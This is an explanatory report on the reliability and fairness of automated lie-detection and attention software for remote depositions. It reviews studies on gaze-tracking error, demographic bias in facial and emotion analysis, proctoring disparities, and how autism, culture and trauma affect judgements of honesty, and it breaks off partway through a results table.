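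Whether a webcam can detect reading depends on the size of the text. If the witness sits 60 centimetres from a line of 60 letters that is 15 centimetres wide, the eyes' sweep back to the start of the next line covers about 14 degrees, which a calibrated tracker should detect. A typical jump of eight letters covers only about two degrees, roughly the size of the tracker's error.

The average error alone isn't enough to judge whether the software can detect reading, because part of that error may be a constant offset. If the software always places the witness's gaze three centimetres too far left, it still records the pattern of jumps and sweeps. Random error from frame to frame does more harm, since it can hide a small jump or create a false one.

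A person who wants to avoid detection can also make their eye movements smaller. Reading a column of text five centimetres wide, just below the camera, takes a sweep of only about five degrees. If an app shows one word at a time, the eyes hardly need to move sideways.

A witness may also have a good reason to read. For example, counsel may have put a contract on the shared screen and asked her about the third paragraph. Her eyes would make the same movements whether she was reading the contract or a text from her lawyer.

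Companies already sell employers software meant to detect job candidates reading out AI-generated answers. Above the Law's *An AI Proctor For Remote Depositions* (2026) describes one such tool, from the start-up Qlay, which analyses eye movements and speech and can use the candidate's phone as a second camera at the side. Stephen Embry, the lawyer who wrote the article, suggests using it in depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial, but says he has no way of knowing how accurate it is.

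Qlay's chief executive, Tom Nakata, told Embry that about 40% of candidates in remote interviews use AI to cheat, and Embry thinks the share in depositions is probably similar. Neither gives data for witnesses, who answer under oath and usually have a lawyer present. As with lies, the share of flags that are right depends on how common the behavior is. A tool might catch 80% of people who are reading answers and wrongly flag 10% of those who are not. Its flags would then be right 84% of the time if 40% of people were reading, but only 30% of the time if 5% were.

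Research on remote interviews doesn't answer this question. *Skin-Deep Bias* tracked gaze to check whether people noticed the appearance of a computer-generated interviewer. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality* (2026) used data from an AI interview to study what makes webcam gaze tracking reliable. Neither study used witnesses or tested whether software could tell if a person was reading.

Coaching doesn't always involve the eyes either. In November 2021, the Florida Supreme Court suspended a lawyer, Derek James, who had repeatedly texted a witness while opposing counsel questioned her. The deposition was by telephone, according to Insurance Journal's *Texting the Witness During Video Deposition. There’s an App to Prevent That* (2021), so there was no video to analyse. Embry recalls lawyers tapping a witness under the table or coughing as a signal, which a gaze tracker would miss.

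### Why honest witnesses look away

People often look away to think. *Effects of social gaze on visual-spatial imagination* cites a study in which people questioned by an interviewer on a video screen looked away from it more while thinking or speaking than while listening. A lawyer taking a remote deposition would likewise see the witness look away from the screen just as the witness starts to answer.

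People are more likely to look away when a memory is harder to retrieve. *Visual distraction during word-list retrieval does not consistently disrupt memory* describes an experiment in which people looked away more often the further back in time they had to remember. In another experiment, people were filmed alone in a room while typing answers to increasingly difficult questions. With no interviewer present, any glances away can't have been attempts to avoid eye contact.

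The usual explanation is that looking away shuts out distractions. *Look into my eyes* argues that an interviewer's face may be one of them, since following someone's expression can use up attention that an eyewitness needs for remembering. The evidence that looking away helps memory is less certain. According to its title, the word-list study found that visual distraction did not consistently make recall worse. People may look away when they try to remember even if it doesn't always help.

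The direction of a glance isn't enough to tell whether a witness is remembering or reading. In *Gaze direction as a facial cue of memory retrieval state*, people tended to look up when they searched their memories. But in one experiment, 39% of glances during the recall of personal memories went slightly downward, which is also where a witness would look to read notes at the bottom of her screen.

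Cooke notes that in remote depositions, repeated glances off camera can make lawyers suspect coaching, although many witnesses look away instinctively. Software that flags every glance would put a number on how often a witness looks away, but would not give lawyers better grounds for suspecting coaching.

The timing of a witness's glances might help distinguish remembering from reading in some cases. A person who is remembering may look away briefly, then look back at counsel while speaking, while a person reading a long answer has to keep looking at the text. But short prompts need only a glance, and a witness describing something complicated from memory may look away throughout. Researchers could test this by asking some people to answer from memory and others to read from a hidden script.

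### Checking the verdict

A verdict that a witness has stopped paying attention or is reading answers is easier to check than a verdict that the witness is lying. If software reports that a witness's eyes were shut for two seconds, anyone can watch the recording and count the frames. Drowsiness is less visible, but several measures of it agree. *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images* cites research in which observers' ratings of how sleepy drivers looked matched the drivers' own reports, their brain waves and how well they drove.

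Mind-wandering is more like lying, because observers can't see it directly. Bodonhelyi and colleagues note that it still has no reliable objective marker, so the labels depend on people noticing and admitting that their attention drifted. A student in an experiment usually has little reason to hide this, but a witness may have more if admitting it would make her look careless.

Self-reports are a weaker basis for lie detection because they come from the people who may have lied. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) used applicants' own accounts to label honest and deceptive ways of making a good impression. It reports that AI judged these from faces and head movements far better than human interviewers did, but describes the accuracy of such labels as debatable. It recommends using the results only to choose follow-up questions.

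Correctly detecting that a witness is inattentive or reading doesn't show whether her testimony is true. A tired witness can remember the signature accurately, and one who reads from notes may have written down exactly what she saw. Counsel can check on the spot whether she is reading by asking her to turn the camera round and show the desk and the second screen. But to show that her answer about the signature was a lie, counsel would need evidence from outside the recording, such as proof that she was in another city that day.

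## Do the cameras and software measure every face and eye equally well?

No. In the first extensive test of how gaze estimation varies by ethnicity, average errors were larger for Black people than for White people in nine of ten comparisons. Emotion-labelling programs also make different mistakes about different groups. Glasses, eye shape and some medical conditions can disturb the measurements in any group. All these errors are separate from the question of whether a glance or a frown has anything to do with lying.

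### Gaze

Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested five programs that estimate gaze directly from pictures. They trained all five on Gaze360, a collection of recordings of people indoors and outdoors, and tested them first on Gaze360 and then on GazeCapture, which shows people using phones and tablets.

Neither collection came with labels for ethnicity or sex, so the researchers used a program called FairFace to estimate both, and a person corrected its obvious mistakes. That check matters because FairFace's own accuracy is uneven. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a large image collection, reports that FairFace's accuracy on race is 93.7% for White faces and 75.4% for others.

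The table gives each program's average error, measured as the angle in degrees between the estimated line of sight and the true one. The group labels Caucasian, Asian and Afro-American are the study's own.

| Program | Gaze360: White | Asian | Black | GazeCapture: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
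| PureGaze | 10.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| GazeTR | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 40.8 | 41.8 | 37.7 |

On Gaze360, all five programs were most accurate for White people and least accurate for Black people. On GazeCapture, the order varied by program. GazeTR was most accurate for Asian people and MCGaze for Black people, although MCGaze's error of about 40 degrees makes it useless for everyone.

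Of the five programs, CrossGaze had the smallest gap between Black and White people on the Gaze360 collection (0.8 degrees) but the largest on GazeCapture (4.4 degrees). A good result in one setting may not carry over to another, so an auditor has to test the exact program a court would use on video like the court's own.

The auditor also has to compare more than two groups. GazeTR's average errors on GazeCapture differ by only 0.4 degrees between Black and White people, but they are about three degrees larger for White people than for Asian people. Even the 0.4-degree gap understates the difference between Black and White people, because if you rank each group's errors from smallest to largest, errors at the same rank differ by 2.6 degrees on average. Two groups with similar average errors can still have different risks of a very large error.

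Differences between men and women were smaller, below one degree in all tests except the test of MCGaze on GazeCapture, where the error was 2.5 degrees larger for women.

The study's statistical tests make these gaps look more certain than they are, because they count frames rather than people, and one person can supply many frames. Akgül and colleagues don't know what causes the gaps. The programs may have had too few examples to learn from, since only about 7% of the frames in each collection show Black people. The researchers also suggest lower contrast around the eyes, poorer lighting, or recording conditions that happened to differ between groups. Unlike these five programs, OpenFace fits a model of the eyeball, so its gaps could be larger or smaller.

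### How a few degrees become "looking away"

Suppose the witness looks straight at counsel's picture throughout her twelve-second answer. Her screen is 60 centimetres away and the picture is 21 centimetres across, so its edges are about 10 degrees from its centre. The software must label each estimated angle as either "looking at the questioner" or "looking away".

If the software places her gaze 8 degrees too far to the left, the estimate still falls on the picture, and all 300 frames count as looking at counsel. If the error is 12 degrees, none do. That four-degree difference is slightly less than CrossGaze's error gap between Black and White people on GazeCapture.

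The deception classifier receives only that percentage. If the liars in its training clips looked away more than the truth-tellers, it will give her a higher deception score. A language model that writes a report from the same measurements may add that she avoided counsel's eyes throughout. Replaying the video would show counsel her eyes but not the layout of her screen.

Real errors usually scatter around the true direction instead of all falling on one side. If they scatter equally in every direction and follow a bell curve, the share of frames wrongly marked "looking away" is

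share = exp( −π*r*² / 4*m*² )

where *r* is the angle from the centre of a round target to its edge and *m* is the average error. With a 10-degree target and CrossGaze's averages on Gaze360, the software would mark a White witness as looking away in 44% of frames and a Black witness in 50%, even if neither ever looked away. With its averages on GazeCapture, the figures would be 76% and 84%. The gap between the groups is a real unfairness, but on these figures the program is unfit to judge either witness.

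Psychologists who study eye contact allow for such errors. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* describes an experiment in which pairs worked together about 1.5 metres apart. Their wearable trackers were off by 1.73 to 3.37 degrees, and at that distance a face's eyes and mouth are less than 3 degrees apart, so the team counted a look anywhere on the partner's face as eye contact. The participants were Dutch and Japanese, and the researchers expected data quality to differ between the two sites, partly because of physical differences such as nose size.

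### Landmarks and action units

Less evidence exists about how well software locates the parts of a face, and the clearest concerns age. *Discovering Geometric Biases in 3D Face Reconstruction* (2026) examined the statistical templates that programs use to rebuild a face in three dimensions. Errors rose with age in nearly every region of the face, because the templates smoothed away folds and creases. One template's errors on men's cheeks had a correlation of 0.88 with age, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

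The study measured the shape of the face, so it doesn't show how large the errors in landmarks or head angles are. But OpenFace also fits a three-dimensional face model when it estimates head pose, and that model may fit an older witness less well.

Age can affect action unit measurements too. *Remembering past emotions*, a study that used OpenFace, warns that software can mistake wrinkles around the eyes for a smile or a frown. It also cites research in which OpenFace did worse when glasses covered the relevant part of the face. OpenFace's correction for a person's usual appearance should remove the effect of some permanent creases, but it can't measure a brow hidden by thick frames.

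The evidence on sex is more reassuring but narrow. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) compared OpenFace with expert coders on 24,600 photographs. For action unit 12 (AU12), the pull on the lip corners, accuracy was 88.7% for men and 88.5% for women. For AU6, the raising of the cheeks, it was 85.9% and 86.0%. Both action units are part of smiling. The comparison did not include AU4, AU7 or AU23, the brow, eyelid and lip movements that a developer would use to infer tension.

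There is even less evidence on ethnicity. *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* cites a test of OpenFace on a small dataset of Japanese people, in which accuracy was generally high but varied between action units.

Developers can also set their software in a way that hides a difference between groups. *AFFDEX 2.0* (2022) describes a commercial toolkit trained and tested on about 55,000 videos of people of varied age, sex and ethnicity. Its makers adjusted each action unit's detector so that it wrongly reported a movement 2% of the time on a set of validation videos. That 2% is an average, so if one group made up a tenth of the people, the rate could be 11% for them and 1% for everyone else. The makers did publish average performance by demographic group, which buyers should expect from any supplier.

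### Emotion labels

Some systems feed the classifier emotion labels such as "angry" or "afraid", which have the longest record of racial differences. For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Rhue ran 400 official photographs of NBA basketball players through two commercial programs. On average, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as White players, and Microsoft's Face API rated them as three times as contemptuous.

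In an example Rhue gives in The Conversation, Face++ scored the smiles of Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward almost equally, at 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But it rated Collison, who is Black, as 27% angry and Hayward, who is White, as 0.13% angry.

The two programs were biased in different ways. Face++ rated Black players as angrier no matter how much they smiled. Microsoft's program showed a racial gap when the expression was ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smile widened. Few witnesses smile broadly under cross-examination, so a program like Microsoft's would be most biased in a hearing.

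Those programs are now eight years old, but in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) found a similar pattern in two research models. They ran the models on photographs labeled by apparent race, took a sample of the faces classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, and checked what each face was actually doing.

| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
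|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

Each figure is a share of the negative labels, so 51.2% means that about half of the Black faces with a negative label were neutral, not that the models called half of all neutral Black faces angry or sad. Counting both smiling and neutral faces, a negative label was wrong at least 84% of the time for Black people and 56% for White people.

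Khan and Stinson treat any difference from the figure for White people as bias, which goes a little too far. If the White people in the photographs scowled more often, a larger share of their negative labels would be correct, even if the model treated every neutral face alike. The figures still show that a court could rely little on a negative label, and even less when the witness is not White.

In *Faces of Fairness* (2025), Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor avoided that problem by comparing how often models recognised an expression when it was present. They tested seven models on four collections of photographs and scored the differences between groups from 0 (none) to 100. Averaged over seven expressions, the scores ranged across models from 12 to 15 for race, 4 to 8 for sex and 2 to 5 for age. For fear, the emotion that many lie-detection theories rely on most, the race score ranged from 7 to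 27.

POSTER, the most accurate model, averaged 62% accuracy across the expressions but was less fair by race than the simpler MobileNet, which averaged 57%. POSTER scored 14.6 for race and MobileNet 12.0, where a lower score is fairer.

A supplier's own accuracy figure may be no evidence that its software is fair. Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, tested FaceReader 10, a commercial program. They confirmed its developer's figure of 98.7% on posed photographs of 22 actors, all born in the Netherlands. The 30 actors in the developer's other test collection were all White and Polish.

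On video of 91 actors chosen for variety in age, sex and ethnicity, FaceReader's accuracy was 14.9%, below the 17% or so expected from guessing among the six emotions. The drop from 98.7% can't be attributed to ethnicity, because the videos also had weaker expressions and poorer picture quality. A result below chance may even indicate a processing fault, since the team joined all the clips into one long file for FaceReader. But the 98.7% came from too narrow a group of faces to reveal any racial gap.

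General-purpose models also perform unevenly across groups. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, asked four of them whether two photographs showed the same person. Gemini 2.5 Flash was least accurate for Asian women, at 80%, compared with about 95% for Black women and White men. Google's Gemma 3n and Microsoft's Phi-4 were least accurate for Indian women, at 64% and 55%. Matching faces is a different task from reading expressions, so this is only indirect evidence about emotion labels.

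A judge who looks through a supplier's training pictures could easily miss a racial bias in them. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports three experiments in which 769 people looked at pictures supposedly used to train an emotion detector. In some versions the happy faces were mostly White and the sad faces mostly Black. Most participants noticed no bias, and many became suspicious only when they saw the system make mistakes about Black people. Black participants were more likely to notice, especially when the pictures linked Black faces with sadness.

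### Eyes and eyelids

An eye tracker's estimate of gaze direction can be steadily offset from the true direction (poor accuracy) or can jitter (poor precision). *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* reports that narrow eyes reduce both accuracy and precision. Contact lenses, small pupils and downward-pointing lashes reduce accuracy, while glasses reduce precision. A steady offset can make a witness seem to look away throughout, and jitter can make her eyes seem restless.

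Eye colour may also affect tracking, but sources differ on which colours are harder to track. The same review reports that infrared trackers track blue eyes less precisely than brown ones, while *Combining First-Person Video and Gaze-Tracking in Medical Simulation* lists dark irises, long lashes and drooping eyelids among the reported sources of interference.

Sometimes the tracker fails completely. *An Open-source Static Threshold Perimetry Test Using Remote Eye-tracking (Eyecatcher)* describes a visual field test that relies on an eye tracker. The tracker couldn't reliably follow the eyes of nine of 113 people. Five of those nine were of African descent, whereas the vast majority of the 104 people it could track were White or East Asian. Two of the nine wore very strong glasses, but none of the 104 did. Nine failures are too few to separate the effect of ethnicity from other causes, and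 the researchers don't know why the tracker failed.

A squint causes a different problem because the two eyes point in different directions. *Gaze, visual, myoelectric, and inertial data of grasps for intelligent prosthetics* includes one participant with a squint. The researchers couldn't calibrate their tracking glasses for this person, and about half the gaze samples were invalid.

Even when OpenFace produces a number in such a case, it can be wrong because it averages the two eyes. If a witness's right eye looks at the centre of counsel's picture and her left eye turns inwards by 24 degrees, the average is 12 degrees off. In the earlier example, that would put her measured gaze outside the picture for the whole answer.

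Eye shape can also set off a drowsiness alarm. Suppose a system counts an eye as closed when its aspect ratio (height divided by width) falls below 0.20. A witness whose open eye measures 30 pixels wide and 5 pixels high has a ratio of 0.17, so the software would record her eyes as closed for the entire hearing. A drooping eyelid would have the same effect. This is an old problem in consumer electronics. Rhue mentions cameras that identified Asian faces as blinking.

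PERCLOS, with its threshold of 80% closure, avoids this error if the software first measures how far each person's eyes normally open. For this witness, the eye would then count as closed only when the opening fell below one pixel, but software can't reliably measure such a small opening in an ordinary webcam picture.

### Facial muscles

Facial palsy weakens or paralyses muscles, usually on one side of the face. The mouth may pull to one side, and the eye on the weak side may not close fully in a blink. OpenFace gives one figure per action unit for both sides of the face combined, so it may score half a smile as a faint one, or miss a blink that only one eye completes. Subtracting the person's median appearance removes some of the resting face's lopsidedness, but the two sides will still move differently when they speak.

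Cosmetic injections of botulinum toxin between the eyebrows can have a similar effect. For several months, the toxin weakens the muscles that draw the brows down and together, so AU4 will stay low even if the person is trying to frown. Electrodes on the skin would also record a weaker signal, because the muscle itself is less active.

People with Parkinson's disease often move their faces less and blink less. The camera may record this correctly, but software that measures tension by a lowered brow and tightened lips would tend to rate them as relaxed, while software that treats stillness as tension would rate them as tense.

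### Exam-monitoring software

Universities have used webcams to watch people at home for longer than courts have, so exam software offers the closest field evidence. According to *Watching the watchers* (2022), a study of software for law exams, such programs use facial recognition to check that the right person takes the whole exam and doesn't look away to consult something else. Both checks fail if the software can't find the face.

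The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes how Areeb Khan, a law student in New York, tried to sign in for a practice bar exam. The software, Examplify, displayed a message that it couldn't identify his face because of poor lighting. He added lights and then moved to the brightest room in his flat, the bathroom, but it still couldn't identify him. He began to suspect that his dark skin was the cause.

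One student's experience can't establish the cause, but *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* offers systematic evidence. Researchers at the University of Louisville examined the records of about 357 students from one exam in each of four science courses in autumn 2020. The university used Respondus Monitor, which flags events such as a missing face, a second person or a lost internet connection, then rates each student as low, medium or high priority for review by the instructor.

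The researchers classified each student's skin tone from a photograph, using a six-point scale. Two raters gave the same score for only 47% of a sample of 40, but their scores were within one point of each other 97.5% of the time. The team therefore merged the scale into three groups.

| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam |
|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 |

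Students with darker skin made up about a ninth of the total but received about a third of the flags. They were also more likely to get a medium or high priority for review. The software flagged Black students for an average of 2.8 minutes per exam, compared with 0.85 minutes for White students.

These totals include flags for poor internet connections, so face detection may not explain the whole difference. A few students with very many flags could also have raised the average for a group of 41. Still, the instructor sees a list of suspicious events with the highest-priority students at the top. If the software fails to detect a student's face, the report can list the student as missing from the frame, which presents a technical failure as something the student did.

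Flagging rates did not differ significantly between men and women overall, but women with the darkest skin were far more likely to be flagged than darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex. There were only 24 women with the darkest skin, so the size of that gap is uncertain. An audit that compared only men with women would have missed the gap.

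## Does the same behaviour mean the same thing across cultures, disabilities and trauma?

The same behaviour does not mean the same thing in every group. Honest people differ in how much they look at a questioner, move their faces and fidget, and some of those differences are related to culture or health. Even with perfect measurements, a system can wrongly flag honest people in one group more often than in another because it treats their ordinary behaviour as a sign of lying. Most of the evidence is about human judges, and very little research has tested whether machines make the same mistake.

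### Why perfect measurement is not enough

Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, filmed 59 adults answering questions about an envelope said to contain $20. Nobody had taken the money, and everyone truthfully said so. The 30 autistic adults looked away for an average of 35% of the time (standard deviation 14 percentage points), compared with 29% (standard deviation 11) for the 29 non-autistic adults.

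Suppose a system flags anyone who looks away more than 40% of the time. If the time spent looking away follows a bell curve in each group, the system will flag 17% of honest non-autistic people and 37% of honest autistic people. The false positive rate more than doubles because autistic people look away six percentage points more on average and vary more from person to person.

A more cautious threshold would flag fewer people but make the ratio between the two groups worse. At 50%, the system would flag 3% of honest non-autistic people and 14% of honest autistic people, so the risk would be about four times as high for autistic people. These rates are only illustrations, because the difference in average gaze was not statistically significant.

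### Eye contact and culture

The idea that liars look away is nearly universal. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* describes a survey led by Charles Bond in 58 countries, in which 64% of people named looking away as a sign of lying, and it was the most common answer in 51 of the countries. Customs about eye contact vary much more across cultures than this belief does.

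According to a 2022 article in The Advocate, a Canadian legal journal, many Indigenous cultures place less emphasis on eye contact and sometimes consider it disrespectful or intrusive. A witness who lowers her eyes when counsel questions her may therefore be showing respect. The article also says that people judge demeanour least accurately when the speaker comes from another culture. But it is legal commentary, not an experiment, and Indigenous peoples differ from one another, so a court can't use it to determine how a particular witness normally behaves.

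Developers have no reliable table of normal eye contact to look up. *Variations in the Appearance and Interpretation of Interpersonal Eye Contact*, a review of research from around the world, found no clear pattern across populations. Many of the studies it covered did not describe the nationality, culture or religion of the people observed.

Some of the best evidence on interviews comes from an experiment in the Netherlands, cited in *To freeze or not to freeze* (Van der Zee, Poppe and colleagues, 2019). Surinamese participants showed more of the behaviours associated with lying (looking away, smiling and laughing) than Dutch participants did, even when they were telling the truth.

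*Impression Formation Framework on Police Prejudice* (Vrij, 1993) describes four experiments in which 798 Dutch police officers watched filmed interviews that varied the interviewee's skin colour, beliefs and behaviour. The officers formed a worse impression of people who looked away more, smiled more, moved their hands more and spoke less fluently. Vrij called this pattern "black" nonverbal behaviour, although black skin itself improved the officers' impression.

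This result suggests that withholding information about race from a classifier may not prevent racial bias. A classifier given only gaze angles, head angles and action units has no direct measure of skin colour, but it could still penalise the behaviour that made the officers suspicious.

*Race and Police Reliance on Suspicious Non-Verbal Cues* (Johnson, 2007) found a similar problem in the United States by analysing 240 encounters between police and citizens frame by frame. Avoiding eye contact, smiling often, hesitating in speech and gesturing more were poor signs of involvement in crime, and all varied strongly with race or ethnicity. The footage came from the television show *Cops*, so it was not a random sample, and the study examined involvement in crime rather than lying.

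Expecting to be stereotyped may also cause such differences. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Stereotype Threat in Police Encounters*, the more Black men expected police to stereotype them as criminals, the more they expected to freeze up, look nervous or avoid eye contact. White men did not show this pattern. The men were predicting how they would act in an imagined encounter, but their answers suggest how suspicion could make people behave in ways that seem to justify it.

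An experiment by Van der Zee and colleagues is evidence against large cultural differences, at least in body movement. They put motion-capture suits on 60 South Asian and 30 White British interviewees at Lancaster University. Half told the truth about playing a computer game and handing in a lost wallet, and half lied. The South Asian participants worried more about ethnic stereotypes, scoring 3.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.9 for the British, but culture made no significant difference to how much people moved their heads, limbs or whole bodies.

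Liars in this experiment moved about 65% more than truth-tellers, which contradicts Sharon Leal's view that liars tend to move less. The suits did not record gaze or facial expression, in which the Dutch experiment had found differences. All the participants were students or employees of one British university, so the South Asian group may have been more used to British manners than a witness testifying from Karachi would be.

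### When observers and words mislead

*Black and White Lies* reports six studies with 605 participants, in which White people judged Black speakers truthful more often than White speakers. Eye tracking in one study showed that the judges looked at the "lie" button sooner when the speaker was Black. The researchers concluded that people were probably correcting a biased first reaction. A machine trained on these verdicts would learn to favour Black speakers, but it might learn the opposite bias if it were trained on quick reactions.

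People usually read ordinary expressions better on faces from their own group, but *An Overview of Facial Micro-Expression Analysis* (2020) describes an experiment in which Chinese observers recognised micro-expressions more accurately on White faces than on Asian ones. Training did not remove the gap. If human coders label the training examples for a micro-expression detector, their labels may be less reliable for some faces than for others, even when the camera records every face equally well.

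A system is even harder to correct if the same behaviour points to lying in one culture and honesty in another. There is some evidence of this in what people say. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* describes research in which details about space and location were a sign of lying among North African and Pakistani people but a sign of truth among Arab and White British people. Denials and other negations were a sign of lying among Arab and Pakistani people but did not help distinguish lies from truth among White British or North African people.

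A language model that assesses the transcript along with the video could therefore misjudge a correctly transcribed answer. *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* notes that almost everything known about verbal signs of lying comes from Western participants. These studies do not show that signs in the eyes or face reverse in the same way.

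### Testifying in a second language

Speaking a second language can make an honest witness less convincing. In a Swedish experiment, people watched a film of a violent assault and described it by video call, some in their native Swedish and others in English, a second language. The two groups were equally accurate. Swedish observers watched 18 people from each group and rated the second-language speakers slightly less credible, at 4.5 out of 7 compared with 4.9.

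The researchers checked 680 of these witnesses' statements for 12 behaviours, including shifts of gaze, brow movements and nods. None reliably distinguished correct statements from mistakes, or second-language speakers from native speakers. The witnesses shifted their gaze during 62% of correct statements, so looking away was normal for honest people who remembered accurately.

The observers must have reacted to something else, perhaps accents or their own prejudices. A video-only system might avoid that bias, while one that also analyses sound could reproduce it. But 36 witnesses are too few to rule out real differences in behaviour. In correct statements, for example, second-language speakers showed expressions such as grimaces or tightened eyelids 19% of the time, compared with 11% for native speakers.

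None of these studies tested testimony through an interpreter. A witness who uses one may look at the interpreter's picture instead of counsel's, and she has to wait for the translation before she can answer. Software that measures her response time from the end of counsel's question will count the interpreter's speaking time as hesitation. This error could matter a great deal, because Huckauf found slow answers to be the most reliable sign of spoken lies.

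### Truthful autistic people judged deceptive

Lim and colleagues showed their videos of the envelope interviews to 1,410 people online, each of whom watched one. About half rated how deceptive the speaker seemed, from 2 (truthful) to 12 (deceptive). Autistic speakers were rated 0.86 points more deceptive on average, although every speaker was telling the truth. The other observers rated credibility and gave autistic speakers lower scores for competence and character.

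The researchers had expected looking away, repetitive movement and a few other behaviours to explain this, but none did. Trained coders found no significant difference between the groups in any of these behaviours, even though 28% of the people who rated deception gave looking away as a reason for their judgement.

The researchers then asked the observers to rate the same speaker again, supposing that the person was autistic. The difference in deception ratings fell to 0.20 points and was no longer statistically significant. The observers seem to have stopped treating unusual behaviour as suspicious once they had another explanation for it. A deception classifier cannot allow for autism unless somebody supplies the diagnosis, and a witness may not want to disclose it to a court.

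Autistic witnesses may be judged more favourably than autistic suspects. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by Katie Maras and others in which mock jurors found autistic and non-autistic witnesses equally credible. Those witnesses gave an uninterrupted account of a staged first-aid incident and had no obvious reason to lie. A witness under cross-examination has to answer someone who may be accusing her of lying, so her position is partly like theirs and partly like a suspect's.

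In *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview*, Logos, Lim and colleagues (2025) interviewed 43 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults by video in the style of a police interview. The autistic group maintained their gaze 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the non-autistic group, and showed facial expressions 52% of the time, compared with 59%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

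The clearest differences were in speech. Autistic people paused for longer, took figurative language more literally and varied their pitch more, but even these differences were no longer significant after a strict correction for the number of behaviours tested. The 19 behaviours together did distinguish the groups. A classifier that combines many weak signs might therefore detect autism even if no single sign is enough to identify it, and, depending on its training data, misclassify it as deception. The study did not test such a classifier.

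Autistic people also differed widely from one another. Those who looked away more were not consistently less expressive or more prone to repetitive movement. This makes it hard to describe one typical autistic pattern of behaviour that a system could be trained to ignore.

There is no sign that autistic people lie more than others, so a higher rate of accusations against them is harder to defend. *Autistic adults’ inclination to lie in everyday situations* found no significant difference in how inclined autistic and non-autistic adults said they were to lie, though autistic adults said they were slightly less inclined.

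### Anxiety, ADHD, medication and trauma

The envelope interviews do not show which behaviours make honest people look deceptive. Lim, Young and Brewer (2022), in *Atypical behaviours found in some mental health conditions*, tested this with six professional actors. Each actor gave the same truthful interview several times, once normally and the other times while looking away, fidgeting, showing little emotion or talking at length about palm trees. Each of the 392 observers watched one video.

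Fidgeting and the irrelevant talk about palm trees made actors seem more deceptive. Looking away and keeping a flat expression had no significant effect on how deceptive they seemed, although a flat expression made them seem less caring. Because the same actors followed nearly the same script each time, the experiment is good evidence that fidgeting itself can arouse suspicion. The result for looking away also fits Hartwig and Bond's finding that people rely on eye contact less than they claim to.

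Fidgeting is a common symptom of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so people with ADHD may also be suspected of lying. This is an inference from results with actors, since none of these experiments studied people with ADHD as a group. A video system might make the same mistake, depending on its training data.

Lim and colleagues explain that people with social anxiety often find eye contact difficult because they fear the interaction. If a witness with social anxiety is accused of lying because they avoid eye contact, the accusation could make them more anxious and so make them avoid it more.

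Depression, schizophrenia and some psychiatric medicines can flatten facial expression, as Parkinson's disease does. A change of prescription could therefore alter a witness's score even if she is just as honest as before. Drugs can also affect the pupils. Opioids, for example, make them smaller, which would interfere with any system that looks for the slight widening some experiments have linked to lying.

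An honest witness may not show the distress that people expect after trauma. Lim and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which people found rape complainants who cried or looked distressed more credible than those who smiled or showed little emotion. Yet emotional numbness is a recognised symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), so a complainant with PTSD may describe an assault with a blank face.

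A machine that treats signs of fear as evidence of lying, as Shen and colleagues' game-show classifier did, could make the opposite mistake and flag as lying a distressed complainant whom human observers would believe. This risk is hypothetical, because the meta-analysis concerns human judges and Shen and colleagues did not test trauma survivors.

Van der Zee and colleagues cite research in which a depth camera measured behaviours associated with PTSD, including rhythmic fidgeting and rocking. In their own experiment, a simple rule based on total body movement separated liars from truth-tellers with 74% accuracy. A traumatised witness who rocks in her chair could therefore produce the same kind of measurement as a liar, and the rule could not distinguish the two.

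### One game show in four countries

Huang and colleagues tested machine lie detection across cultures more directly. Their T4-Deception collection comes from versions of the game show *To Tell the Truth* in the United States, Germany, Vietnam and Bulgaria. Three contestants claim the same identity, and only one is telling the truth. The collection has 1,695 clips, averaging 3.65 seconds, and each shows a different person, so a system can't do well by recognising faces from its training data.

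The team trained its language-model system, DecepGPT, on each country's clips and tested it on all four countries. The table shows its accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on US (876 clips) | Tested on Germany (702) | Tested on Vietnam (66) | Tested on Bulgaria (51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 64.7% | 59.5% | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Germany | 57.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Vietnam | 55.5% | 54.9% | 63.1% | 58.8% |
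| Bulgaria | 58.2% | 56.5% | 54.6% | 61.5% |

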